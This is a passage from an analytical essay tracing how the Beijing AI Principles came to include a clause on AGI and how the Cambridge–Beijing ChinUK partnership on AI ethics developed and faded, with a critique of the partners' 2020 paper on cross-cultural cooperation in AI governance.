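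Even this domestic discussion drew partly on foreign sources. Huang Tiejun made his forecast about AGI in response to the news that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Zeng quoted the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, decades before anyone founded an institute for existential risk, that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine. A Chinese AI researcher could pick up the worry from Wiener, from the newspapers or from the Asilomar principles, and might not remember which came first.

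The clause probably came from both this reading and Zeng's own research. Foreign texts had made AGI a recognised subject for AI principles and given him something to compare. His long-standing interest explains why he noticed that most lists ignored AGI, and why he added augmented humans and nature.

### Meetings before and after the release

Zeng met prominent existential-risk researchers before the Beijing AI Principles came out. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019), the programme of the Puerto Rico conference, shows that on the morning of 6 January Zeng debated possible paths to AGI with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Irina Higgins of DeepMind; and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. That afternoon Ó hÉigeartaigh gave his talk on racing. Danit Gal moderated the next panel, on globally shared goals, which included Bing Song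 of the Berggruen Institute. The day before, Huang had joined a panel on whether people should build superintelligence at all.

Those conversations may have encouraged Zeng, but they cannot have given him the idea for the clause, because he had already published his recommendation on AGI in December. Earlier contact is possible. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Yi Zeng* dates his fellowship at its China Center to 2018–2020, so he had at least one link to an American think tank around the time of the study. But the institute is not an existential-risk organisation, and the fellowship does not show that anyone there discussed superintelligence with him.

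In his talk at the same conference, Tse asked the audience to support an emerging "Beijing Consensus in AI safety" through local partnerships, contact with researchers and technical workshops. BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles in May under the Chinese title *Rengong zhineng Beijing gongshi*, or "Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence". "Beijing Consensus" was already a familiar name for China's approach to economic development, so Tse and the drafters could easily have borrowed it separately. Tse may also have known what Zeng's group was planning, or the drafters may have taken the phrase from him.

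Tse also ended his slide on ethical principles with the name of Zeng's linking project. Here the influence ran from Beijing to a Western audience, and it seems to have run the same way in the formal partnership with Cambridge. *Establishing a China-UK Initiative for AI Ethics and Governance* announced that partnership, ChinUK, on 24 April 2019. The first item in its research plan was to link and analyse the world's AI principles, which Zeng had been doing since the previous year. His project's page, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), appeared on the same website that day. The second item was technical work on safe and ethical AI. The announcement does not mention AGI or a forthcoming set of Beijing principles.

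A month was also very little time for a new partner to influence a text that several universities and institutes were about to endorse. The workshop that brought Zeng and other Chinese scholars to Cambridge took place in July, after the release. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* lists no Western organisation among its drafters or endorsers.

In 2019 CSER claimed influence on other AI guidelines, but it did not claim any part in the Beijing AI Principles. That spring it told its management board that advice from two of its researchers, who had responded to a public draft, had helped to influence the European Union's ethics guidelines, "affecting behaviour across Europe". It also reported that several of its researchers had contributed to the IEEE's guidance and that, in Puerto Rico, its staff had helped to shape the AI-risk community's agenda for the next two years. By the autumn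 it was still listing the European guidelines among its policy results and had added the July workshop to its academic work.

That silence is evidence against a direct role, because CSER took credit for answering a consultation and would probably have mentioned contributing to China's best-known AI principles. But it isn't conclusive. LCFI was the formal partner, so the credit might not have been CSER's to claim, and CSER might have kept quiet about foreign help with a Chinese initiative out of tact.

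In June 2019, when a national committee that included Zeng issued its own principles, he told China Daily that some 40 nations and international organisations had already published guidelines. He thought it crucial for China to take part and "provide its own knowledge and experience" (Zhang, 2019, *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*). He also said that many AI scientists had no training in judging the long-term social and economic effects of what they built. According to Gal's essay for Nesta, the heads of Baidu and Tencent had both called for AI ethics rules during the annual political meetings in March 2019, and Baidu's wanted China to share its distinct wisdom with the world. These motives help explain why Beijing wanted its own list, but they are a weaker explanation for the sentence on superintelligence.

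The remaining possibility is that someone from Cambridge, Oxford or the Future of Life Institute commented privately on a draft during BAAI's consultation. Such a comment could have changed a word or helped keep the clause in, but a lead drafter had already made the same recommendation in print.

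## What did Cambridge and the Chinese scholars do together?

Between 2018 and 2022 the Cambridge researchers and their Chinese partners organised a few workshops, opened a joint centre and wrote one paper. Their first subject was trust, which they took up at a United Nations summit in Geneva a year before the Beijing AI Principles came out.

### Geneva and Peking University, 2018

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, runs a summit called AI for Good. In 2018 Huw Price and Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM and the University of Padova, led one of its four tracks. According to the transcript, ITU's *Trust in AI* (2018), Price said on 16 May that AI systems had to deserve trust and that people had to trust one another. Users needed to trust developers, and developers had to work together across national, commercial and academic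 borders. His team had prepared nine projects and wanted concrete results by the next summit. Rossi hoped the track would grow into a global incubator for such projects, called the TrustFactory.

Trust was a practical choice of topic, because people could discuss it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI might become.

Price had invited Zhe Liu, the Peking University philosopher, to present one of the projects on trust between cultures. Liu was then directing a national white paper on robot standards, but he said he spoke only for himself (ITU's *Building Trust for Beneficial AI* (2018)). He had seen little distrust of AI in China and worried more about people trusting it too much. He said that after an early Tesla accident there in January 2016, the father of the man involved had blamed too much trust in the technology. Liu also doubted whether "trust" was the right word for a relationship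 with a machine, since people normally use it about each other. An engineering professor from Hong Kong replied that people did not need to trust an AI system if they could demand its accuracy figures. Another participant asked whether trust in AI was really trust in the engineers, companies and governments behind it (Digital Watch's *Building trust for beneficial AI* (2018)), a question closer to the Cambridge group's later work with China.

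The University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research, claims that LCFI's research "set the agenda for discussion among all UN stakeholders" in AI policy. The university's evidence was a web page naming the people who led the track, which does not show what the UN agencies took from the discussion.

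The Geneva track probably led to a conference in Beijing. On 17 and 18 November 2018, Peking University opened a Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity and held a conference called "Building Trust for Beneficial AI", which was also the title of Liu's session in Geneva. The programme, Peking University's *Inaugural Ceremony of the PKU Centre for Philosophy* (2018), lists Price among the people unveiling the centre and as a keynote speaker on "Networks for Beneficial AI". The University of Cambridge (2018) confirmed that he gave the keynote. Yang Liu of Cambridge was to chair the session in which Yi Zeng spoke. Price, Zhe Liu and Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute were to run a closing round table on a "Future Network". The programme therefore included most of the people who later ran or advised ChinUK, which opened a year later, but not Ó hÉigeartaigh.

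This event is the earliest known to have brought Zeng together with people from Cambridge, and it took place a month before he posted his comparison of AI principles. Someone could have talked to him there about planning for AGI, but that is unlikely to have changed the paper much, since he and his colleagues must have started such a large comparison well before then. Zeng's own talk was about "brain-inspired living becomings", so he was already interested in future minds.

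### The Cambridge workshop of July 2019

The Chinese scholars came to Cambridge for a workshop called "Cross-Cultural Trust for Beneficial AI" on 11 and 12 July 2019, six weeks after the release of the Beijing AI Principles. CSER reported that Yang Liu, Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh led it. The guests from China were Zeng, Song, Zhe Liu, Chuang Liu of Fudan University and Victor Li of the University of Hong Kong. Participants also came from the University of Bath and from Keio University in Japan.

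The organisers wanted to deal with obstacles to international cooperation that came from different ways of thinking about trust, and to connect existing projects that encouraged dialogue between China and the West. According to CSER's event page, *Cross-Cultural Trust for Beneficial AI*, the workshop was invitation-only and had support from LCFI, CSER and the Intellectual Forum at Jesus College, Cambridge. CSER's Hauser-Raspe workshop series also supported it. None of these supporters published the cost.

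The workshop was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Almost everything known about the discussion comes from footnotes to the 2020 joint paper, where Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues report that mistrust between the United States and China came up throughout. Several participants knew of meetings on the geopolitics of Chinese AI that had excluded Chinese participants, or had been at events where people asked "what should be done about China". Several Chinese scholars said that people in China tended to treat the West as if it were all like the United States. Participants also offered a softer translation of a phrase in China's 2017 AI plan.

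These observations are useful, but they come from a small group who already favoured cooperation. The authors acknowledged that the participants could not represent the range of opinion in their regions. There is no published agenda or full list of participants, and the footnotes mention no disagreement between the British and Chinese sides.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill then gave a public lecture on norms for digital technologies. In Geneva the year before, Zhe Liu had drawn on O'Neill's work on trust, and O'Neill later commented on a draft of the joint paper.

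Several organisations counted the workshop as their own work. CSER included it among ten expert workshops in a report covering about six months. ChinUK lists it as a highlight of its cooperation, although ChinUK officially launched four months after the workshop. ZLAIRE, a group with a website at the University of Luxembourg, describes it in *Workshop at LCFI* as part of a joint project on AI, robots and reasoning. Adding up the activities in these organisations' reports would therefore count the same two-day workshop several times.

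### The launch of ChinUK

Zeng's side named no British institution when it announced the China-UK initiative in April 2019. The China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance was to be based at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Innovation Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

The official launch followed in Beijing on 4 November 2019, with Zeng and Price as co-directors. ChinUK's *The Official Launch of ChinUK Centre for AI Ethics and Governance* describes Price exchanging copies of a memorandum of understanding with Cheng-Lin Liu, vice-president of CASIA. Such memorandums usually record an intention to work together and commit neither side to much. CASIA and LCFI do not appear to have published the text, so it is unclear whether this one included any money, posts or deadlines.

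Price, Yang Liu, Danit Gal and Martina Kunz, all from LCFI, spoke at the first joint workshop. Price said China would lead in developing AI and that its voice would be "just as important" in global conversations about the technology's effects. Zeng hoped the partnership would contribute to "a shared future of Human-AI Symbiosis", an idea he had been developing before he worked with Cambridge.

Both governments knew about the centre. ChinUK's list of those at the ceremony includes Anthony Myers, then head of digital and cyber policy at the British Embassy, and Xiuquan Li, deputy director of a Chinese science ministry research centre on AI. Gang Cao, a deputy director of BAAI, also came. Their presence suggests that neither government objected to the centre, but it is weaker evidence that either planned to use the results, since officials attend many ceremonies.

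ChinUK's staff list has 15 names:

| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Co-directors | Zeng; Ó hÉigeartaigh, who took over from Price in 2021 |
| Honorary director | Price |
| Collaborating fellows | Vincent Müller (Alan Turing Institute and Leeds); Pascale Fung (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology); Bing Song (Berggruen Institute); Zhe Liu (Peking University); Weiwen Duan (Chinese Academy of Social Sciences); Yang Liu (Cambridge) |
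| Research fellows | Enmeng Lu, Cunqing Huangfu, Kang Sun, Zizhe Ruan, Xuan Tang and Dongcheng Zhao, all of CASIA |

Everyone on the list has a post elsewhere, and there is no sign that anybody worked for ChinUK full-time. All six research fellows came from Zeng's institute. Two of them, Lu and Huangfu, had written the 2018 comparison of AI principles with him, and ChinUK's plan to compare such principles largely continued that work. The British side had senior academics who could give talks and chair meetings, but no junior researchers assigned to the centre. This is a normal way to start an academic partnership, but it meant that ChinUK depended on a few busy people continuing to find time for it.

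### Meetings from 2020 to 2022

The joint paper came out in May 2020. The journal had received the manuscript on 3 January, two months after ChinUK's launch, so the paper drew more on the July workshop than on any research programme at ChinUK.

On 28 and 29 September 2020 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, held an online dialogue on AI with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. ChinUK counts it as a joint workshop because Zeng and Price contributed, though the two academies ran it as part of a longer series. Claire Craig, the society's director of science policy in 2018, may have been another connection, since she had belonged to the Geneva trust team and chaired Zhe Liu's session. The Royal Society (2021) does not name the participants or attribute opinions to them in its summary note.

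Most of the dialogue was about current research, health and climate change. On ethics, participants compared China's pandemic health codes, whose data the government was responsible for protecting, with Britain's contact-tracing app, which was designed to preserve privacy. They also discussed why harmony appears in the Beijing AI Principles but not in Western ones. They suggested research fellowships and funding schemes to keep British and Chinese researchers in contact. ChinUK lists no such fellowship or grant among its later activities.

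Two LCFI researchers also spoke at a 2020 international workshop on AI ethics and sustainable development. Gal spoke about AI ethics in Asia, and Adrian Weller spoke about fairness in machine learning. In 2021 Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh started a series of translations.

They also revived the cross-cultural workshop, which met on 4 December 2021. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance organised it with LCFI, Tsinghua University's Center for AI Governance and a network on AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, according to the centre's *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. The stated purpose was to discuss distrust, a lack of interest in other cultures' values, and the difficulty of coordinating across regions. A year later the organisers advertised the next workshop in almost the same words.

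Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-chaired that workshop on 9 December 2022. In *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023), CSER called it the third annual workshop, although more than two years had passed between the first and the second. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance lists speakers from Brazil, Russia, New Zealand, South Africa and elsewhere, including a Brazilian diplomat who had helped negotiate UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Zeng was the only person listed from a Chinese institution. The speakers came from a much wider range of countries than in 2019, but there was less opportunity for the conversation between China and the West that the first workshop was meant to encourage.

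### ChinUK after 2022

No workshop in the series is known after the one in December 2022. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance described the series as ongoing after that workshop, but in June 2026 it still showed no later one. ChinUK's page was still online in June 2026, but it listed no activities after 2021, not even the December 2022 workshop. In April 2026 the only post filed under the centre's name was ChinUK's notice of its launch.

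ChinUK also seems to have lost its separate place within Zeng's institute. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance reused much of the wording of ChinUK's original announcement, replaced "China and UK" with references to the whole world, and now mentions ChinUK as one of its efforts. In August 2026 the center's *Team* page listed Zeng as sole director and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Müller and Gal among its collaborating fellows. LCFI's undated profile of Zeng still calls him ChinUK's co-director. An April 2025 biography on a Singaporean government website lists half a dozen of his positions but doesn't mention ChinUK.

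Neither partner seems to have announced that ChinUK had closed. But the research centre has had no known event for over three years, so it is inactive for most purposes, regardless of how its website describes it. The most likely explanation is that its directors moved on to other work. There is no evidence that either government or university ended the partnership, though pressure from them could easily leave no public record.

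LCFI kept some contact with Chinese institutions by other routes. Bing Song gave the keynote at its 2023 conference on AI and culture, on ideas from East Asian philosophy, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Many Worlds of AI*. The conference was part of a programme that Cambridge ran with the University of Bonn, with funding from a German foundation.

Speaking to Gabbott for *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* in 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh compared academic contact of this kind to the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met "all the way through" the Cold War. Pugwash is a high standard, because much of its value came from continuing when governments were barely talking. The last known workshop in the Cambridge–Beijing series took place nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, just before AI became a much bigger political issue.

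### How large was the joint work, and how much of it concerned AGI?

ChinUK lists one joint publication, the 2020 paper, and LCFI's profile of Zeng lists it as his only output with the centre. The partners organised four workshops together in about three and a half years, including the launch. ChinUK has published no budget; for comparison, LCFI started with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust. Cambridge's case study on LCFI's influence covers ChinUK in part of one paragraph.

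In that paragraph, the University of Cambridge claims that ChinUK's success had a "significant influence" on the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, and that the foundation was by then investing in similar collaborations with China. The university bases this on a testimonial from the foundation's chief executive, but the lines it quotes are about the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and do not mention China. The case study names none of the new collaborations, and ChinUK was only about a year old at the time. ChinUK may well have encouraged Nuffield's interest in China, but readers cannot check this from the case study.

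Little of the joint work that is open to view was about AGI or existential risk:

| Date | Event or output | AGI or existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Geneva trust track | Zhe Liu kept to existing and near-future technology |
| November 2018 | Peking University conference | Huang Tiejun spoke on why strong AI is possible |
| July 2019 | Cambridge workshop | Absent from the stated aims |
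| November 2019 | ChinUK launch | Absent from the directors' statements |
| May 2020 | Joint paper | A short passage on superintelligence near the end |
| September 2020 | Royal Society dialogue | One paragraph in the summary |
| December 2021 | Second cross-cultural workshop | Absent from the announcement |
| December 2022 | Third cross-cultural workshop | Absent from the panel questions, though one asked about risky fields in AI |

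Recordings of the last two workshops are online, and speakers may have raised AGI in ways the announcements do not reflect. But an organiser who wanted to discuss it would normally put it in the programme.

The main evidence for a larger role is a sentence in the Royal Society note saying that researchers from both countries were collaborating with LCFI on "long term strategic research on the risks of AGI". If that is accurate, existential-risk research was part of the partnership in 2020. But the sentence does not identify the researchers or a project, and none of the joint outputs fits the description. It could refer to early plans, private conversations or, on a generous reading, the 2020 paper.

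According to the same note, some researchers warned that talk of AGI could "fuel fears" and endanger the benefits of existing AI, which may explain the silence. The partnership needed the goodwill of a Chinese state institute, a British university and officials from both countries, so it had good reason to keep to trust, culture and ethics in public. It is equally possible that most of the philosophers involved found those subjects more interesting.

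The July 2019 workshop was the best opportunity for a frank discussion of AGI, since it was private and Zeng had just published a call for research on the subject. The 2020 paper does not mention such a discussion, although the Chatham House Rule would have allowed it to report one without names, as it did the complaints about mistrust. So AGI was probably not a large part of the two days.

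## Why did the 2020 paper hold that cooperation was possible despite different values?

The Cambridge workshop of July 2019 led to one substantial publication, the joint paper of May 2020. In it, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues disputed a common view that "Eastern" and "Western" values differ too much for the two sides to agree on how to govern AI. They focused on East Asia, Europe and North America because those regions had the most influence over AI and its governance.

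Their argument has four premises:

1. Misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between the regions, relative to fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose.
2. Countries can cooperate without agreeing on rules for every use of AI.
3. People can agree on practical rules while disagreeing about the values behind them.
4. International networks of experts can influence powerful states and companies.

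The 2020 paper concluded that there was "reason to be optimistic", and that academics could start work without first settling old philosophical disputes or decades of political tension. It expected deep disagreements to remain about the individual and the state, and about how closely civilian and military work should mix. It also said it was naive to assume that the regions could share every major ethical principle. Gabbott later described the paper as showing that a global agreement on regulating AI was "notably achievable", which is a stronger claim than the paper made.

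The argument could hold even if the mistrust were fully justified, because rivals who fully understand each other can still agree on practical rules. The premise about misunderstanding matters mainly for deciding what to do first. If ignorance is a large part of the problem, the translations and exchange visits recommended in the paper are a sensible start.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues relied on the workshop and on other people's research, policy documents and journalism, and collected no new data. These sources are enough to argue that cooperation is possible, but they only weakly support a claim about how much of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding.

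### Privacy and social credit

The 2020 paper argued that the common Western claim that China cares little about data privacy was usually very broad and came with little evidence. In 2019 China's police ministry investigated 683 apps and banned 100 of them for failing to protect users' data, and in December the industry ministry listed another 41 that had to make changes. The paper also argued that Chinese observers who took America for the whole West missed the large differences between American and European privacy law.

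The app bans show that the Chinese government was willing to restrict companies, but they would not reassure a critic worried about the government's own access to data.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had a stronger case on social credit. Western politicians and journalists had described a single score for each of China's 1.4 billion citizens. The paper cited several scholars who had instead found separate schemes, with financial institutions issuing most of the scores. Bing Song, who had attended the workshop, had written that many of the measures were meant to tackle problems such as fraud and corruption in local government. Another group had noted that democracies also use blacklists and widespread surveillance.

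Later research on China's social credit system mostly supports the 2020 paper. The Wire China (2023) quoted Adam Knight, a researcher at Leiden University, who thought China had entered a "post-social credit era" after many local schemes had closed or changed. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, also describes many experiments by different agencies. But the scheme it examines in detail does score residents, and rural people face more penalties and have fewer chances of a reward.

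Correcting the mistaken belief in a universal social credit score may not reduce mistrust of the Chinese state by much. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, called the system "more bogeyman than reality" but told readers to worry about more invasive forms of surveillance. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* identified some of these, reporting that domestic security platforms had grown quickly and with far fewer limits.

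The paper gave other examples, including American estimates of Chinese public spending on AI research that may have been wrong by a factor of ten. It also cited survey research which found that Americans and Chinese people held misperceptions about each other. So the misunderstandings were real and fairly common. But testing the premise would require correcting people's errors and measuring how much mistrust remained, and the paper cited no study of that kind. Mistrust can also cause misunderstanding, because people who already fear a government more readily believe the worst about it.

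Ó hÉigeartaigh later put more weight on motives, which matter because better information won't do much to correct an error that somebody finds useful. He told Gabbott that if there was a race, it was between American technology companies, and that he worried about people using China to justify "pushing ahead faster than would be ideal".

### The translation of China's 2017 plan

The paper's most specific example is a phrase from the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan. According to the paper, the plan was for China to become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030, but some translators wrote "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then presented this as a plan for dominance.

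The softer wording in the 2020 paper came from workshop participants and from an article by Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister of China. In *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2019), Fu blamed American fears partly on a misreading of the plan. Her online article uses "a major innovation center" rather than "a primary" one, but the point is the same.

China's State Council uses the phrase *shijie zhuyao rengong zhineng chuangxin zhongxin* in its 2017 plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划*. Word for word, this is "world main AI innovation centre". Chinese has no articles, so the translator has to choose between "a" and "the". *Zhuyao* can mean main, major or principal, and earlier in the plan the State Council uses it in a phrase that clearly means "the world's major developed countries". "A major centre" is therefore a natural reading, and the Chinese does not limit the world to one such centre.

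The phrase "one of the centres" is not in the plan either. Fu (2020) added it, as her explanation of the goal, in *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言*, the Chinese text of a speech she gave in November 2019 on a panel with Schmidt.

English versions of China's 2017 AI development plan differed from the start. The government's own notice was *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (China's State Council, 2017). Early news reports included AP's *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* and Wang's *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (2017), written for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The 2020 paper criticised the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The Foundation for Law and International Affairs (FLIA) made another translation, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (China's State Council, 2017).

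| Version | China's goal for 2030 |
|---|---|
| China's State Council, English notice | "a global innovation center" |
| AP | a "leading world center" |
| Wang, for CGTN | "the world's premier AI innovation center" |
| DigiChina | "the world's primary AI innovation center" |
| China's State Council, translated by FLIA | "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world" |
| Fu | "a major innovation center" |

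The Chinese broadcaster CGTN used wording at least as strong as that of DigiChina's Western translators, although it credited Reuters with some of its material. DigiChina's translators wrote "major" when the same Chinese word described developed countries.

The translation also explains less of Schmidt's alarm than the 2020 paper suggested. In *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, Schmidt (2017) said that he had read the plan, then summarised its timetable without quoting the disputed phrase. He said China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He exaggerated the 2025 goal whichever translation is used, because the State Council wanted only some technologies and applications to reach a world-leading level by then.

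Schmidt was closer to the text on 2030. In the same sentence as the disputed phrase, the State Council said it wanted Chinese AI theory, technology and applications to reach a world-leading level overall. A few lines later, it said it wanted China to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology. Fu included the world-leading goal for 2030 in her Chinese speech but left it out of her English article. The authors were right about the phrase, and they acknowledged that the change in wording was in one sense not substantial. But even a perfect translation would have shown American readers that China, a rival, planned to lead in AI.

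They also thought the plan's main motive was to meet the needs of China's economy and society, not to gain superiority over other countries. The State Council did discuss an ageing population, health care and industrial upgrading at length, but it also called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted China to seize the initiative. Later policy fits the paper's reading fairly well. The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施"人工智能+"行动的意见* (2025) set targets for uptake of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, later drew a similar contrast between China's long-term development goals and Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. A country can want to lead the world in AI without racing to build AGI, and that distinction matters more than the choice between "a" and "the".

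### Which uses of AI need common rules

The 2020 paper held that countries could often take different approaches to health care, where cultures weigh the options differently. It cited 1999 research on the different ethical standards of Chinese and American doctors. An AI system that helps doctors deliver a grave diagnosis might reasonably address the family first in one country and the patient first in another, without either country needing the other's permission.

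Military AI was different because automated targeting could violate humanitarian law, and machines that respond faster than people can think could escalate a conflict that nobody wanted. The paper also called for international agreement wherever companies develop a system in one region and sell it in another. In announcing the paper, CSER gave safety standards as an example of a subject that needs global consensus.

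Countries can cooperate on some things and not others. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) cites some later evidence of such partial agreement. In 2024, Giardini and Fritz found that American and Chinese rules had a good deal in common on algorithmic discrimination and cybersecurity but diverged on content moderation.

The subjects on which countries can safely set their own rules are mostly the easy ones. Military AI is hard because, as the paper pointed out, each country may gain an advantage from it even if all of them end up less safe. Leaving hospitals out of the negotiations doesn't change that. Governments may also disagree about which subjects are domestic. China's national AI principles of June 2019, which the paper quoted with approval, call for a broad international consensus "with full respect for each country's principles and practices".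 A government could use that language to keep almost anything out of negotiations. The paper's answer was that countries have to cooperate even to decide where common rules are necessary, so they need some trust before they can build much more.

### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

To explain how people with different values could still agree, the authors borrowed one idea from law and another from political philosophy.

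The legal idea is the incompletely theorised agreement, a term the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced in 1995. People reach one when they agree on a particular case without settling the theory behind it. For example, three judges might all order a landlord to return a deposit, one because the contract requires it, another because tenants need protection, and the third because predictable rules are good for the economy.

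The philosophical idea is John Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which groups with different moral or religious outlooks support the same norms, each because its own morality favours them. Sunstein's judges, by contrast, can leave their deeper reasons out of the matter. Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile.

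Britain and China might, for example, consider a rule that developers must test whether a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, and must not release it if so. A British liberal might support the rule because everyone has a right to life. A Confucian official might support it because rulers have a duty to protect the people and keep society in harmony, and a Buddhist might support it to prevent suffering. They could all accept the rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. If they could not agree on a general rule, they could start by agreeing that one particular model was too dangerous to release.

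Suppose a government wants to give a model that failed the test to its own military laboratory. The official may accept this for national defence, while the liberal and the Buddhist object. The three had agreed on the rule only for cases where their reasons led to the same conclusion. They would have to settle in the text whether to allow this exception, or each would later interpret the rule to suit their own reasons.

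The paper's main precedent was human rights. It cited the philosopher Charles Taylor, who argued that Western philosophy and Buddhism can support the same rights despite giving very different accounts of a person's place in the universe. Gabbott added the political theorist Joseph Chan, who has argued that Confucianism can support human rights too. She also pointed out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights refers to "duties to the community", which is not far from the Confucian idea of harmony. When the paper came out, Zeng gave CSER a Confucian version of its message: "Be in harmony, yet be different."

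These arguments show that a Buddhist or a Confucian can consistently support human rights, but not that a government which appeals to Confucius will do so. The paper's other precedent, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, is weaker. Countries with very different values had agreed on it, but when the paper appeared, no nuclear-armed state had joined and the treaty had not yet come into force.

### The objection that shared norms are too thin

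In 2009 the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objected to this approach in the ethics of information technology. He argued that if people from different cultures keep only the norms that every culture can justify in its own way, those norms may become too "thin" and lose all their moral content. For example, "AI should respect people" might win universal support because it rules nothing out. Johnny Søraker, who favoured a pragmatic approach, had acknowledged in 2006 that such agreements could be fragile because they have so little substance behind them.

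Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied, following Søraker, that a norm with several independent justifications should be more robust than a norm with one. If Britain stopped caring about one reason for the rule on biological weapons, it might still have others, and China's reasons would be unaffected. The researchers agreed with Wong that it would be bad if several cultures accepted a norm for reasons with little moral content, and they also ruled out cases where one culture uses pragmatic arguments to impose its values on the rest. They wanted a norm that each side had good moral reasons to support, and thought Taylor's account of human rights showed this was plausible.

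The paper's reply deals better with the worry that a consensus is fragile than with the worry that it is thin. Having many reasons for a norm may help it last, but a vague norm can last for decades without changing what anyone does. The paper gives no test for telling a substantial consensus from an empty one. A practical test would be to give both sides the same hard cases and compare their decisions. The rule on biological weapons would do fairly well, because a developer can violate it. "AI should be safe" would do badly, especially in Chinese, where *anquan* covers both safety and security.

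### The Beijing AI Principles as evidence

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues used the Beijing AI Principles as evidence that Chinese and foreign views already had much in common. They quoted the passages on benefiting all humankind, on "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights", and on fairness and transparency. Zeng's 2018 comparison and other surveys had found similar language in many Western lists of principles.

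But the texts were not independent. Zeng, one of the paper's five authors, led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles soon after making that comparison. The overlap shows that Chinese drafters had read foreign principles and were willing to use the same vocabulary. This is encouraging for cooperation, but it is weak evidence that people in China and the West had separately arrived at the same values.

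The overlap between lists of AI principles is also at the wrong level to support Sunstein's idea that people who disagree about abstractions can agree on cases, because the lists show agreement on abstractions and leave the cases open. The paper acknowledges that countries may interpret and rank the same principles differently, for example when privacy conflicts with security, and that agreement on high-level principles does not make them well justified. It suggests that overlapping consensus on practical rules might matter much more than a global set of fundamental values. A few shared decisions about particular AI systems would have been better evidence for that argument than any number of shared principles, but the paper had none to report.

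Later comparisons have found the same gap. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) reports that national frameworks are broadly similar but that governments interpret and rank the principles differently, with China prioritizing sovereignty, social stability and AI that fits communist ideals.

### Can experts move powerful states?

Shared rules achieve little if governments and companies ignore them. The 2020 paper acknowledged that the most powerful of them had little incentive to cooperate, but cited historical examples of experts who had made a difference anyway.

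The 2020 paper relied on the political scientist Peter Haas's work on epistemic communities, the expert networks that Brian Tse had also hoped to build. Officials facing a new technical problem often do not know what their country's interests require, so they ask specialists. If specialists in several countries explain the problem in the same way, their governments may adopt similar policies, even if the governments still dislike each other.

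In the paper's first case, from Emanuel Adler, arms control experts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate by giving them a common understanding of the nuclear problem. In the second, from Haas, a network of ecological experts helped governments coordinate policies to protect the ozone layer.

Both cases were successes, but neither closely resembles AI ethics in 2020. Adler wrote about *national* epistemic communities, and the ideas he traced took hold among American experts with access to their own government before spreading abroad. Ozone scientists could identify the chemicals responsible, and industry could replace them, whereas AI researchers still disagreed about how serious the danger was. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also chose successful cases and did not compare them with cases where experts agreed but governments ignored them.

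The paper's more recent examples had mixed results. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had brought the issue to the United Nations, and 28 countries supported a ban. But the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed one, and China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. At Google, more than 4,000 employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Academics in several countries supported the protest, but Google needed its employees, which gave them leverage the academics lacked.

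The authors also mentioned expert advice on AI to the European Union and the US Department of Defense. They conceded that each had consulted people from its own region, but thought the similarity of the resulting principles suggested wider influence. That may be true, but people who write short lists of values for AI could easily come up with fairness and transparency on their own.

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the comparison with the Pugwash conferences three years after the paper, which does not include it. The comparison supports the claim that academic contact can survive political hostility, but whether such contact influences policy is a separate question. Pugwash also brought together scientists from the two rival powers. The Cambridge group worried most about mistrust between the United States and China, yet the authors named no American university among those at their workshop.

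A closer parallel began in October 2019, three months after that workshop, when CISS, the security institute at Tsinghua University that Fu chaired, started talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The two sides have since held 14 rounds of talks and published three reports on AI terminology, which directly address the kind of misunderstanding the 2020 paper described.

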